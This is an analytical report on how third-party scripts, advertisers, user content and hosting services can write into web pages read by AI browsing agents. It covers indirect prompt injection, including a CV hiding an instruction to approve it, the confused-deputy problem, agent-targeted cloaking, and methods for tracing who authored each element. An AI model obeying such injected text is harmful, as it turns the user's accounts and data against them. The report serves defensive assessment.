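# Transitive trust chains in the environments where AI agents operate

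## What a web page is made of and what an AI agent takes from it

A transitive trust chain is a sequence of parties in which each relies on the next, so that the first depends on parties it never chose. Web pages routinely create such chains. A site's operator adds code from another company, that code fetches material from a third, and the visitor's browser shows everything together under the site's name. For human visitors, the results have long been mostly tracking, slow pages and the occasional malicious advertisement.

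An AI agent is a language model, with the software around it, that reads its surroundings and acts for a user. Many agents now work on the open web. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) lists Perplexity's browser Comet, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Gemini in Chrome and the open-source framework Browser Use among the products that read pages, fill in forms and move from site to site, often while the user is logged in. Such an agent may take in text from every party on the chain and can act on it with the user's accounts.

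### How a browser puts a page together

When someone opens a page, the browser first fetches an HTML document from the site they chose to visit, called the first party. The document contains text and tags, some of which make the browser fetch more files, including images, style sheets, and scripts, which are programs that run inside the page. The browser turns all this into a tree of elements, called the document object model (DOM), and draws the page from it. Scripts can change the tree at any time by adding a paragraph, relabeling a button, or inserting a tag that makes the browser fetch another file. A few seconds after opening, a page may therefore contain a good deal of content that the site never sent.

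Much of that extra material is content or code from third parties, meaning anyone other than the first party. The Web Almanac's *Third Parties* (2025), a chapter in a yearly survey of how the web works, sorts them by purpose into categories that include advertising networks, analytics services that measure visitors, services that host shared code, support chats, video players, consent pop-ups, and tag managers, whose scripts tend to load many other scripts. At least nine in ten pages use at least one third party. The true share is higher, because the survey counts third-party code that a site copies onto its own server as the site's own.

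Users' comments, reviews and listings usually sit in the site's database and arrive inside the site's own document, next to the operator's text. A script may write an advertiser's words straight into the main document, or the words may sit in a frame (also called an iframe), a separate document embedded in the page and often served from somewhere else. Ads delivered in these two ways look alike on the screen, but the browser treats them very differently.

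### What the same-origin policy keeps apart

Browsers separate parties by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin roughly as the combination of scheme, host name and port that a document came from. If any one of these differs, the origin is different, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same page have different origins. The same-origin policy lets content interact freely with other content from its own origin and restricts what it can do with content from other origins.

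Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, illustrate the policy with a user who has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's in another. The attacker's page cannot read or alter the bank's page, and even if it loads the bank's page inside a frame, neither document can read the other. According to web.dev's *Same-origin policy*, a page may generally embed a resource from another origin but may not read it. The policy restricts sending less than reading, so a form on one site may submit what the user typed to a different site.

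Remote scripts fall outside this protection. If a document contains a script tag that points to another company's server, the browser fetches and runs the file, and "the document grants all the privileges it has" to that file, as Barth puts it. A support company's chat script loaded this way can read every field on the page and rewrite any sentence, whereas the same company's chat window in a frame from its own origin can do neither. The operator cannot easily give one script fewer privileges than the others, because browsers do not isolate resources within an origin, and a script that lacks a privilege can usually obtain it through another script that has it.

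| Content | Who writes it | Origin it belongs to | What it can do in the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's own document and scripts | The operator | The site's | Read and change the whole main document |
| Remote script in the main document | The supplier | The site's | The same |
| Frame from another origin | The frame's owner | Its own | Run code inside the frame, without reading the page around it |
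| Image | Whoever supplies the file | No authority from any origin | Appear on the page |
| User's comment, with executable markup stripped out | Any user | The site's | Appear on the page |

The last row depends on the site operator stripping executable code from comments, so that the browser treats them as inert text. Any code the operator fails to strip runs with the site's authority, a fault known as cross-site scripting.

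Origins correspond only roughly to parties. Barth gives the example of a university that hosts every student's web page under one host name, so the browser treats pages by many people as a single origin. Conversely, a company may spread its pages over several subdomains, each a separate origin under the same management. A list of the origins on a page therefore doesn't reliably identify its writers, meaning all parties able to place or change content that the agent will read.

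### Explicit, implicit and transitive trust

*The Chain of Implicit Trust* (Ikram, Masood and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard vocabulary for these chains and the simplest example. The BBC's page loads a script from a widget company, and when the script runs, it loads content from an advertising company. The BBC's trust in the widget company, at level 1, is explicit because the BBC chose that company. Its trust in the advertiser, at level 2, is implicit because the BBC didn't choose it, and the same would be true of any company the advertiser brought in at level 3 or deeper. The whole sequence is called an inclusion chain, and its depth is the number of levels. A single page can start several chains, which together form a tree.

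Trust is transitive when it passes along a chain. If the BBC relies on the widget company, and the widget company relies on the advertiser, then the BBC relies on the advertiser. People tend to trust a friend's friend less than a friend, but in a browser trust need not weaken with distance. If the widget's code inserts the advertiser's script into the main document, that script runs with the BBC's full authority, as the widget's did. If the widget instead loads the advertiser's content in a frame from another origin, the advertiser's script does not get that authority. The widget company makes this choice, and the BBC may never know about it.

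A site's operator can examine the suppliers it picked itself but, as Ikram and colleagues observe, has little or no view of what loads further down the chain. Earlier studies mostly grouped all third parties together, which hides this difference. About half of the 200,000 most popular sites implicitly trusted at least one third party, a few of them through chains more than thirty levels deep.

### How an agent sees a page and acts on it

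*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model receives the user's instruction and a view of the current page, reasons about the next step and selects an action. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, executes the action and includes the result in the next view it supplies. The model has no contact with the page except through the harness.

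An agent receives a web page as HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot, or a mixture of these. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on web pages from the past, shows an early Wikipedia home page in all three forms. The HTML has many nested tags, and the page's title takes up several lines. The accessibility tree, a condensed description that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids, reduces the title to a single line containing a number, the word "heading" and the text itself.

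Each form has drawbacks. Raw HTML is long. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field for a weight in kilograms, which takes more than a hundred lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility tree. The tree is only as good as the site's markup, though, and many sites have gaps in theirs. Screenshots preserve layout and emphasis, but analysing them is slow and expensive. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for site owners by Kulikowski and More, describes modern agents as combining the sources, using the markup to list interactive elements and a screenshot to show how they are arranged. It also describes a proposed standard, WebMCP, under which a site would declare its functions to agents directly.

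The way an agent views a page affects which words reach the model. Browser Use works from the HTML, which Kang and colleagues note can contain text that is hidden, off-screen or too faint for a person to notice. Claude's and Gemini's computer-use agents work from screenshots and may have to scroll to see a button further down the page. WebSurfer, part of Microsoft's AutoGen framework, relies on the accessibility tree. None of these views was built to record provenance, meaning which party created or changed a piece of content. Iqbal describes an advertisement and the site's own checkout button as both just text after the page is converted.

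To act on a page, the model refers back to the view it was given. With a text view, the harness numbers each element, the model replies with an action and a number, and the harness clicks or types there. With a screenshot, the model gives coordinates instead. In a logged-in session, the site treats the click as authorized by the user. Iqbal notes that much of web security assumes that a person is watching the browser and taking these actions. For example, browsers block some operations until the user interacts with the page, ask permission before a site uses the camera, and show the site's origin in the address bar.

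The agent also has a memory that the same-origin policy was not designed to govern. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, explain that these browsers keep a history of instructions, observations and responses, so what the agent read on one site remains available on the next. The policy stops a script from carrying data between origins but lets a person copy and paste, and an agent is neither a script nor a person. Suppose a page embeds a frame from another origin, and the user asks the agent to summarize the page in a text box on that page. If the agent includes the frame's contents, it moves data across a boundary that no script could cross, even though no attacker is involved.

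### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker's usual method is indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content an agent reads so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter feeds the CV to the model.

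Older injection attacks exploit a similar confusion between data and commands, but a database can prevent them by receiving the query and the visitor's input separately, so that it never executes the input. Language models have no equivalent protection because they receive everything as one stream of text and predict what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as database injection does. The browser maker Brave reaches the same view in *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* (2026), and adds that running the model on the user's own machine does not fix the underlying fault. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not separate instructions from data.

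An attacker does this because the agent can do things the attacker cannot. Similarly, an office assistant who holds the company's payment card and has been told to handle the mail might receive a letter demanding payment for a subscription nobody took out. If the assistant trusts the letter and pays, the sender has got money from a card they never had. In computer security, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy.

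The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given a compiler, a program that translates other programs, permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records. Hardy traces the fault to the fact that the compiler had authority from both the user and the staff and no way to keep the two apart. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the permission.

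That last detail also applies to agents. If a model can only read strangers' comments and summarize them, the worst those comments can cause is a bad summary, but they can do much more harm if the model is also connected to a mailbox. Hardy's remedy was to make the compiler present the specific permission for each file, so that users could direct output only to places they were entitled to write. David C doubts that any remedy inside the model can be as complete. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends ordinary code that restricts what the system can do. Iqbal also puts the controls outside the model, where page content cannot influence them.

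The agent gives the BBC's advertiser at level 2 a new route to the BBC's page and the visitor's email. Without the agent, the advertiser cannot touch either from its frame. If the harness includes the frame's text in the model's view, the advertiser can try to reach them through the agent by writing a sentence, without any code. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude more generally that where an agent reads across origins and can act, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

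### The questions of the assessment

One can assess what an agent inherits from such a page by tracing hostile text from the party that writes it to the harm it does.

1. Who can write? The answer includes the operator, the suppliers it chose, the suppliers they brought in, advertisers and users.
2. Whom does the agent read? A writer whose words never enter the model's view cannot instruct the model, although a script may still change the words of someone whom the agent does read.
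3. How often do suppliers fail? This concerns honest companies that lose control of their code. An advertiser or a commenter can post hostile text without breaking into anything, so a low rate of compromise settles only part of the risk.
4. What do integrity checks cover? A site can have the browser compare a file with a known fingerprint, or limit where scripts may come from, and each measure leaves some writers untouched.
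5. How often does hostile text work? That depends on the model, the harness and the persistence of the attacker.
6. What limits the harm? If the text gets through and the model obeys it, the outcome depends on what the harness lets the agent do, and with whose authority.

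## Listing everyone who can write into a page

A list of everyone who can write into a page has to include companies whose scripts run on it, even if they display nothing of their own, because those scripts can change text that others wrote. It also has to include people with no technical access, such as shoppers who leave reviews, because the agent may read their text along with the rest of the page.

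### The kinds of writer

On an online marketplace's product page, the operator wrote the template, the menus and the checkout button, and can change anything else. In practice, "the operator" means everyone with a login to the publishing system, including contractors.

The operator also chose some suppliers, such as an analytics service and a support chat. A supplier's script in the main document has the site's full authority, so *You Are What You Include* (Nikiforakis et al., 2012) counts the supplier's server as part of the site's security perimeter, the set of machines from which an attacker could control the site's code. Suppliers then bring in their own suppliers, with which the operator often has no dealings.

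Advertisers need a separate entry because they pay to put words on the page and may change between visits. An exchange can auction the space while the page loads. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2017) note in *Security Challenges in an Increasingly Tangled Web* that exchanges commonly serve content directly from the bidders. They quote the Washington Post, which called the contents of such ads "even more of a black box" and had no way to block particular resources in them. An inventory can therefore list the exchange and the advertising space, but seldom the advertisers.

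Users and sellers write the listings, reviews and answers to buyers' questions, and need only an account to do so. They cannot change anyone else's text as long as the operator strips executable code from their submissions. On a marketplace or forum, though, they may have written most of the text on the page.

Some vendors work under the site's own domain, so the browser treats their content as part of the site. At the lowest level, the site depends on services that translate its name into an address and services that store and deliver its files. These services don't normally write into the page, but a name service can send the browser to a different page, and a delivery service can alter a file on its way to the visitor.

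| Writer | What it can place or change | How it appears in the browser's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Anything in the site's own documents | As the first party |
| Supplier the operator chose | Anything in the main document if it supplies a script, otherwise only its own frame or image | As a third party at level 1 |
| Supplier's supplier | The same, depending on how the supplier loads it | As a third party at level 2 or deeper |
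| Advertiser | The ad's words, picture and link, and sometimes code | Often only as the exchange or ad server |
| User or seller | Listings, reviews, comments and messages | Only as the site's own content |
| Vendor under the site's domain | The same as a supplier the operator chose | As the first party |
| Name or hosting service | Anything that depends on it or passes through it | Not as a separate party |

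### Rebuilding a chain from the browser's requests

A page's HTML lists the resources the operator included, but not what the scripts then load. To find the rest, researchers open the page in an automated browser that runs the scripts, then reconstruct the chains from the browser's network traffic.

1. The browser logs every request together with its initiator, which is the tag, script or frame that triggered it.
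2. Software links each initiator to whatever it requested. The links form a tree with the site at the root.
3. The software shortens each address to its registrable domain, the part that an owner can register. This turns player.bbc.com into bbc.com. A public list of suffixes prevents it from shortening bbc.co.uk to co.uk.
4. Any domain that differs from the site's counts as a third party, and its level is the number of steps from the root.

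HTTP Archive's *2024 Web Almanac* (2024) gives two examples of loading chains. In the first, a site loads Google's tag manager, which loads Google Analytics, which loads DoubleClick, Google's advertising service. In the second, the tag manager loads something from Facebook. The first chain has three levels but involves only Google besides the site, while the shorter second chain involves both Google and Facebook.

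Initiators matter because a request from a script in the main document appears to come from the site itself, so a simple log would wrongly put the new party at level 1. *Measuring and Analysing the Chain of Implicit Trust* (Ikram, Masood and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of their 2019 study, avoids this error by having the crawler record the address each script came from.

Grouping by domain is convenient, but it separates bbc.com from bbc.co.uk, and google.com from gstatic.com, although each pair has one owner. Kumar and colleagues also recorded which network each file came from, to group files by organization. This can combine unrelated companies that rent space on the same network. Nine of the ten domains that sites used most on two large cloud networks belonged to advertising campaigns, which a count by network would attribute to the cloud companies.

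The finished tree shows which party caused another to load, but not what each one wrote. A script that rewrites a paragraph using text it already holds makes no request, so the change does not appear in the tree.

### What the surveys measured

The earliest of the main surveys, by Nikiforakis and colleagues, covered only scripts. They visited up to 500 pages on each of the 10,000 most popular sites, more than 3.3 million pages in all, and 88.45% of the sites included at least one script from another domain. Most sites relied on a small number of outside servers for scripts, but one relied on 295. The survey did not reconstruct chains, so it doesn't show which suppliers the operator chose and which were brought in by those suppliers.

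The same study used archived pages to follow sites over time. In 2010, about 45% of the sites with usable copies had at least one remote script that had not been there the year before, up from 24% in 2001. A new script can come from an existing supplier, so these figures don't measure how often sites added new companies, but they suggest that a year-old inventory may be out of date.

In October 2016, Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the chains by trying to load the home pages of the top million sites, and they succeeded with 944,000. The median site loaded 73 files, 23 of them from nine other domains. About 33% of the sites loaded something implicitly, as did 70% of the leading news and sports sites. The Los Angeles Times home page implicitly loaded 64 files from 44 outside domains.

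They intended to count only content from a different owner, which would exclude a supplier loading more files from its own servers. But their lists include Facebook loading files from fbcdn.net, its own delivery domain, on about 9% of sites. So probably somewhat less than a third of sites depended on a company unknown to the operator.

In a 2019 study of the home pages of the top 200,000 sites, Ikram and colleagues found that 95% loaded something from a third party and 49.7% implicitly trusted at least one third party. Implicit trust was slightly more common among popular sites, at 55.1% of the top 10,000 and 47.9% of the bottom 10,000. Long chains were the exception. The paper reports that 84.91% of sites had chains of fewer than three levels, but also that 80% had chains of three levels or fewer. The two figures cannot both be right if they use the same definition.

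The longest chain, on the Russian news site rg.ru, had 38 levels. An advertising company and a technology site called each other repeatedly, so the chain was very deep but had very few writers.

The makeup of the chains changed with depth, as the figures from the two versions of the study show.

| Level | Requests | Different third-party domains | Scripts, as a share of requests | Advertising domains, as a share of requests |
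|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,212,245 | 57,375 | 30.6% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 1,566,841 | 8,617 | 16.7% | 37.3% |
| 3 | 405,390 | 1,618 | 12.3% | 46.2% |

Advertising's share of requests doubled between level 1 and level 3, but the total number of requests fell by much more. The percentages work out at about 2.1 million advertising requests at level 1, 580,000 at level 2 and 190,000 at level 3. Most advertising content therefore came from companies the site had loaded directly. Advertising domains made up 1.5% of all third parties but a quarter of the requests.

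The two teams sampled and counted differently, so the move from 33% of sites in 2016 to 49.7% in the later study isn't reliable evidence of growth. The gap is much wider for scripts, which matter most because they can change the page. Kumar and colleagues found implicitly trusted scripts on 13% of the top 100,000 sites, while Ikram and colleagues found them on at least half of sites in the same range of popularity. Two years of growth seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Ikram and colleagues treated every domain other than the site's own as a third party, which probably explains part of it. The share of popular sites that run scripts their operators didn't choose is therefore uncertain, with estimates ranging from about an eighth to a half.

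The newest survey is the 2025 Web Almanac, which HTTP Archive still presented as its current edition in November 2026. Its data come from a July 2025 crawl of 16.2 million sites (*Methodology*, 2025). Among the 1,000 most popular sites, the median page made 129 third-party requests on desktop and 106 on a phone, compared with 83 and 79 across all sites. The median inclusion chain was three levels deep, and the longest had 2,285 levels.

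In the previous year's edition of the Web Almanac, 92% of pages had third parties, against at least 90% in the 2025 edition. The longest chain had 2,930 levels, and 14% of chains were longer than five levels. Chains of thousands of levels are most likely loops, like the one on rg.ru. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that some sites with extreme numbers of files were broken and kept loading until the crawler stopped.

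Between the two editions, the median number of third-party domains fell while the number of requests rose. The 2025 Web Almanac gives two possible reasons for the fall. More third parties may be served under the site's own domain name, and the crawler doesn't scroll, so it misses content that loads only on scrolling. The second reason would explain a fall only if more sites had begun to delay content in this way. Neither reason would mean that fewer companies can write to the page.

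### How half of sites can have no implicit trust when the median depth is 3

Ikram and colleagues found no implicit trust on about half of sites, yet the median chain in the Web Almanac is three levels deep. The surveys are more than six years apart, which may explain some of the difference, but the two findings could both be true of the same web at the same time. The percentage is a share of sites, while the median is taken over chains, so a site with a hundred chains counts a hundred times as much toward the median as a site with one.

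Suppose five of ten sites load two suppliers each, and those suppliers load nothing else. That gives ten chains of depth 1. The other five sites have ten chains each, all of depth 3, for a total of fifty. Half of the sites have no implicit trust, but the median depth of the sixty chains is 3.

Kumar and colleagues found a comparable pattern within a single crawl. Only a third of the sites they studied loaded anything implicitly, but the implicitly loaded files had a median depth of 3. That median excludes directly loaded files, so it could not have been lower than 2. The Web Almanac's median is also 3, but it covers inclusion chains in general and counts steps between domains of the same company, such as those from Google's tag manager to Google Analytics. The two medians therefore do not confirm each other.

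A single tag manager can start dozens of long chains on a page where every other third party loads nothing. A median chain depth of 3 therefore doesn't support the 2025 Web Almanac's inference that most third parties load another one.

Someone reviewing an agent can use the site percentage to assess a list of approved sites. If the list resembles the top 200,000 sites in the 2019 study, about half of its sites will have suppliers that the site's operator did not choose. Chain depth indicates how many companies' decisions may stand between the operator and a given piece of content. Neither figure gives the number of parties that can write into a page.

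### What the surveys miss

All these surveys count parties by domain, so they miss any third party that uses the site's own domain. One technique, CNAME cloaking, uses a record in the domain name system (DNS) that makes one name an alias of another. A shop at shop.example can create the name stats.shop.example and point it to an analytics company's server. The browser then requests a file from the shop's subdomain, and the survey counts the analytics company as the first party. The Web Almanac doesn't estimate how often this happens, so it describes its figures as a lower bound. A reviewer can find these aliases by looking up the DNS record of each subdomain a page uses.

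Server-side tagging is harder to detect. The browser sends its data to a tag manager that the operator runs behind one of the site's own subdomains, and the server passes the data on to outside companies, whose names never appear in the browser's traffic. All of these companies matter in a study of tracking, but they matter to an agent only if they can send something back. A vendor that only receives visitor statistics writes nothing on the page, while one whose code reaches the browser through the site's server can write as much as any other script supplier. Only the operator can say which vendors can do this.

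The count also omits suppliers' files that the operator has copied to the site's own server, with some justification. Nikiforakis and colleagues regard a local copy as the safest way to use outside code, because the operator can inspect it and the supplier can no longer change it. However, the operator must then install updates by hand, and the copy offers no protection if the code fetches more code when it runs, as Google Analytics did.

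Kumar et al. and Ikram et al. measured only home pages, whereas an agent is more likely to be working on a product page or a checkout form. In a separate test of how much this matters, Kumar et al. loaded five inner pages on each of 10,000 sites. On average, the home page loaded content from 87% of the outside domains found across the site's six pages, while the five inner pages together loaded content from only 40%. Home pages are therefore a reasonable guide to a site's suppliers. However, Kumar et al. found the inner pages through a search engine, so the test provides little evidence about pages behind a login.

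HTTP Archive's crawler also visits some inner pages, but it is always logged out, starts with an empty cache and connects from US data centers. An agent logged in to a user's account may see private messages, order histories and sellers' replies, all of which add writers. The crawler also doesn't interact with pages, so it never responds to cookie consent requests. If a site holds back its advertising scripts until the visitor agrees, an agent that clicks "accept" will load scripts from suppliers missing from the crawler's data.

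A single visit doesn't reveal everyone who can write into a page, because the suppliers change between visits. Kumar and colleagues loaded 1,000 sites every hour for five days. The first load revealed 57% of the outside domains they eventually saw, the second added 5.7% and the third less than 1%. Each further visit soon adds little, as they concluded, but more than a third of the domains had still not appeared after three loads. During the main crawl, the advertising company Casale Media brought in content from 65 other domains, and even the three most frequent each appeared only 5 to 7% of the time.

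Ikram and colleagues studied 1,500 sites over 18 days in 2018 and found, more reassuringly, that about 95% of third-party domains remained from one day to the next. The underlying counts, 35 missing domains at level 1 and 232 at deeper levels out of roughly 5,400, appear to cover all 1,500 sites together. If so, an advertiser that disappeared from one site but stayed on another would count as stable. The two results are compatible because the set of companies active on the web changes slowly, even though the selection on a given page changes constantly, mostly at the levels the operator doesn't control.

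Other errors make the number of writers look too large. Images made up 34.4% of level 1 requests and 48.8% of level 2 requests in the study by Ikram and colleagues, and many images contain no words. The most common file that Kumar and colleagues found was a white image one pixel wide, which analytics and advertising companies use for tracking. More than 70% of sites loaded it from another domain. Counting domains can also count a large company more than once. Google served something to 82% of the top million sites in 2016, and in 2025 it owned nine of the ten most common third-party domains. The sites an agent visits therefore often share suppliers, and a fault at one of the largest suppliers could reach the agent on most of those sites.

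The inventory has to come from the agent's own work, though survey figures can indicate what sort of pages it is likely to meet. The reviewer has to record the requests made while the agent carries out typical tasks in its usual browser, logged in and scrolling as usual, and repeat this over several days. The reviewer cannot identify users and sellers from the requests, so he or she also has to go through the page and note each place where someone outside the company can enter text. For an advertising space, the inventory should list anyone able to buy an ad, not only the advertisers that appeared during the test.

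### Hosting and the name system

Content delivery networks (CDNs) store copies of a site's files on servers around the world and send them to visitors. In 2016, according to Kumar and colleagues, CDNs served content to 60% of the top million sites, and almost half of the sites loaded scripts from one. Cloud companies that rent out servers supplied content to 37%. A CDN can change any file it sends unless the browser can check the file.

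Counts of third parties mostly leave these companies out. The 2024 Web Almanac doesn't count the hosting platform a site runs on, such as Shopify or WordPress.com, and it treats a page delivered through the network company Cloudflare as entirely the site's own. That is sensible in a study of what operators add to their pages, but it omits a company that could rewrite the whole page.

DNS, which translates a name such as bbc.com into the numerical address of a server, also involves transitive trust. The owner of each name designates name servers to answer for it, but those servers have names too, which other servers may have to translate first. An attacker who controls one of these servers may be able to send visitors to a false address, and so supply the entire page or replace a script that many pages load.

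Ramasubramanian and Sirer surveyed these dependencies in *Perils of Transitive Trust in the Domain Name System* (2005). A typical name depended on 46 servers, and names belonging to some countries depended on a few hundred. An attacker could have used well-documented faults to hijack more than 30% of the names listed in two large web directories of the time. In slides about the survey, they traced the FBI's public web address to servers under the names of several private companies, including the delivery network Akamai.

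Arends (2006), who had watched Sirer present the work, objected to the count of servers and called the work "more marketing than science" on a mailing list for DNS specialists. He argued that many dependencies may be good if they let more servers answer for the same name, and that long chains of dependencies are more likely to be the problem. He is right about breakdowns, since a name with six servers survives the loss of five. His argument is less persuasive about attacks, because a visitor whose query reaches the one compromised server gets a false answer even if the other five are secure.

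The figure for the share of names open to hijacking is more than twenty years old and should not serve as a current estimate. Most sites now use encrypted connections, and browsers require a certificate issued for the site's name, so an attacker who diverts visitors also needs a valid certificate. This protection is limited because the organizations that issue certificates commonly accept control of a name's DNS records as proof of owning it.

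## Finding whose content the agent reads

The inventory of writers lists who could put something on a page, but an agent reads only part of what they put there. An analytics script may display nothing, so the model never reads its supplier's words, but the script can still change text that someone else wrote. How the harness presents the page also affects which words the model reads.

A site can also send agents a different page from the one it sends browsers. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested this on 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. They loaded each page twice within a minute or two, once as Chrome and once under the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches a page for a user. The requests were otherwise identical. About 74% of the sites sent the same page both times, 5% sent something different to the request under ChatGPT's name, and 21% refused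 that request.

Many of the refusing sites were probably blocking impostors. Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses addresses that Anthropic publishes, retrieved 77% of a sample of pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. Sites behind two delivery networks, Cloudflare and Akamai, accounted for three quarters of the refusals, so a refused agent may read only a notice from the network.

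Most of the altered pages had little to do with AI, since 2.9% of sites also sent a different page to a bot with an unfamiliar name. One major news publisher was a clear exception, sending AI agents a page that an intermediary had built and that included a bank's sponsored text. Ordinary browsers and Google's search crawler received the publisher's page without that text, so someone who made the inventory with an ordinary browser would not learn that the bank was one of the page's writers. An agent that works inside the user's browser normally identifies itself as that browser, so this treatment mostly affects agents that fetch pages from a company's servers.

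Some operators also write openly for agents. Chen and colleagues found that 17% of the domains they reached publish llms.txt, a file meant for language models. About 70 operators use the file to steer models, for example by supplying a preferred description of the business, ranking their own pages above outside sources, or naming products to suggest.

To find out whose content an agent reads, a reviewer has to save the view that the harness gives the model and work out who wrote each part. The view itself seldom helps with this because it doesn't record where its content came from, and the browser's records help only partly.

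### Why the browser names the wrong party

A browser records which document an element belongs to and which origin the document came from. If an advertiser's script adds a paragraph to a shop's main document, the paragraph belongs to the shop's origin. That works for the same-origin policy, but a reviewer who used the origin to identify the paragraph's author would wrongly name the shop.

Iqbal describes a real page where an advertiser's script had created a "Buy Now" button in the site's own document. An agent shopping there would see a button that looks like the shop's, and a harness that checked the button's origin would get the shop's origin. Google's agent in Chrome hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the task, but that wouldn't hide this button because it wasn't in a frame.

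### Tracing who wrote each element

While building INTACT, a prototype defense for agents, Iqbal measured how often this happens. Iqbal sampled the 50,000 most popular sites, taking up to 100 from each of fifteen subject categories, such as news, shopping and health. In September 2026 a crawler tried to open the landing pages of 1,386 sites. It captured 1,270, and the others failed to load, stalled or blocked the crawler.

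The crawler traced authorship while each page loaded.

1. Before any of the page's own code ran, the crawler installed a script that intercepted the browser functions through which other scripts create, insert and change elements.
2. When a script called one of these functions, the interceptor read the call stack, the browser's running record of which code called which. It noted the address of the script that had made the call.
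3. Some code has no address of its own, because another script generates it on the spot. The crawler gave such code a label that led back to the script that had generated it.
4. The software shortened each address to its registrable domain, as the surveys of inclusion chains do, and compared it with the site's domain.

An element counted as third-party if it was in a third party's frame, if it loaded a file from a third party, or if a third party's script had created or changed it. The browser's ordinary records are enough for the first two tests, but the third needs the tracing. On 24 test pages with known authors, the method identified the right party every time. On the real pages, it could not find the script behind 1.6% of the elements that scripts had created or changed.

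### What the tracing found

Third parties accounted for 10% of the elements on an average page according to the browser's records, and 22.7% with tracing. Across all pages, the browser's records wrongly assigned 58.7% of third-party elements to the site, though pages with very many third-party elements weigh heavily in that figure. On the median page with any third-party content, the browser missed 46.5% of third-party elements. It missed at least one on 86% of pages.

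Third-party scripts had created most of the missed elements inside the site's own document. On 65.8% of pages, they also altered elements that the site had created. On 44.6% of pages, one third party altered another's elements, so an element correctly labeled "third party" may still be attributed to the wrong company.

The share that the browser misses depends on what the element does.

| What the third-party element can do | Number found | Share the browser missed | Pages with a missed one |
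|---|---|---|---|
| Load a file | 158,704 | 9.9% | 68.3% |
| Open another page or part of a page | 176,996 | 75.6% | 65.0% |
| Accept typed text | 1,393 | 90.3% | 41.4% |
| Submit a form | 1,659 | 92.2% | 27.6% |

An image or script that loads from an advertiser's server has the advertiser's URL, so the browser's records are usually enough to identify its source. A text field loads nothing, so only tracing can connect it to the script that made it. Browser records are therefore least reliable for the elements an agent is most likely to use, such as links, text fields and forms. There is only about one of these text fields per page, but one is enough for an agent to give a user's address to a company the user didn't mean to deal with.

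News pages had the most third-party content, at 34.3% of elements with tracing, and sites in the "society" category had the least, at 12.9%. A site's subject gives only a rough idea of what its pages contain, so someone reviewing an agent can get better figures by tracing the sites the agent visits. Iqbal has released the code, which runs on an unmodified browser.

### What these figures include and leave out

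This count of third-party elements can include elements whose text the site wrote itself. A script can "alter" an element by attaching an event listener, which is code that waits for a click or a keystroke, so a menu counts as altered if an analytics company tracks clicks on it this way. The count also includes invisible elements, such as scripts and hidden form fields, and counts a one-word label the same as a long paragraph. It therefore doesn't show what share of the text in an agent's view comes from third parties.

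Grouping by domain mislabels some of a site's own content as third-party. The travel site Vrbo keeps files at travel-assets.com and the retailer Sam's Club at samsclubimages.com, and the method treats each domain as an outside company. When Iqbal had a model plan tasks on 1,091 of the pages, 112 plans included a step on an element labeled third-party. In 22 of those, the element came from the site's own domain for static files. In another 58 it came from a company that manages cookie consent, and in the remaining 32 from an embedded service such as a video player or calendar.

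The tracing also identifies the script that made a change, which may not be the script that initiated it. Many sites use shared libraries of ready-made functions. If a site's own code inserts a paragraph using a library on another company's server, the method attributes the paragraph to that company, which overstates the amount of third-party content. The method understates that amount when an advertiser's script uses a library on the site's server, because it attributes the advertiser's paragraph to the site. Nobody has measured how large either error is.

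The study counts anything the site's own server or scripts deliver as the site's content, including customers' reviews and feeds from other companies. This is reasonable in a study of what scripts do to pages, but it leaves out much of the text that strangers write. The crawl also covered only landing pages, which probably have fewer reviews and messages than the pages where agents do most of their work.

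### Visitors' words in the site's own text

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) define content as untrusted if the site's owner cannot vouch for it, wherever it came from. This definition covers what these writers contribute. A review is untrusted even though the shop's server sends it as part of the shop's own page, and so is a hotel's description of itself on a booking site.

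The largest count of such content comes from *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026), which covers 5,664 pages, half from a public archive of popular sites and half from recordings of people carrying out tasks on the web. A language model marked 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, meaning content from users, from sellers and similar parties that the site hosts, or from outside companies such as advertisers. That is about nine pieces per page in the archive and 23 per page in the recorded tasks. The recordings include several steps from the same task, so their pages are less varied, but the difference suggests that a crawl of public pages understates how much untrusted content an agent reads while it works.

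Only 1.2% of these pieces contained something that an agent could click or fill in. Someone checking a page who listed only its buttons, links and fields would therefore miss most of the places where strangers can write. Hostile text in a review usually has no button of its own, so it has to get the agent to use someone else's.

Finding these regions by hand is feasible for a short list of approved sites. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules per site to mark all the untrusted regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. They also tested whether a model could write the rules. They removed all the text from each page, so that hostile words could not influence the result, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge from the structure that remained.

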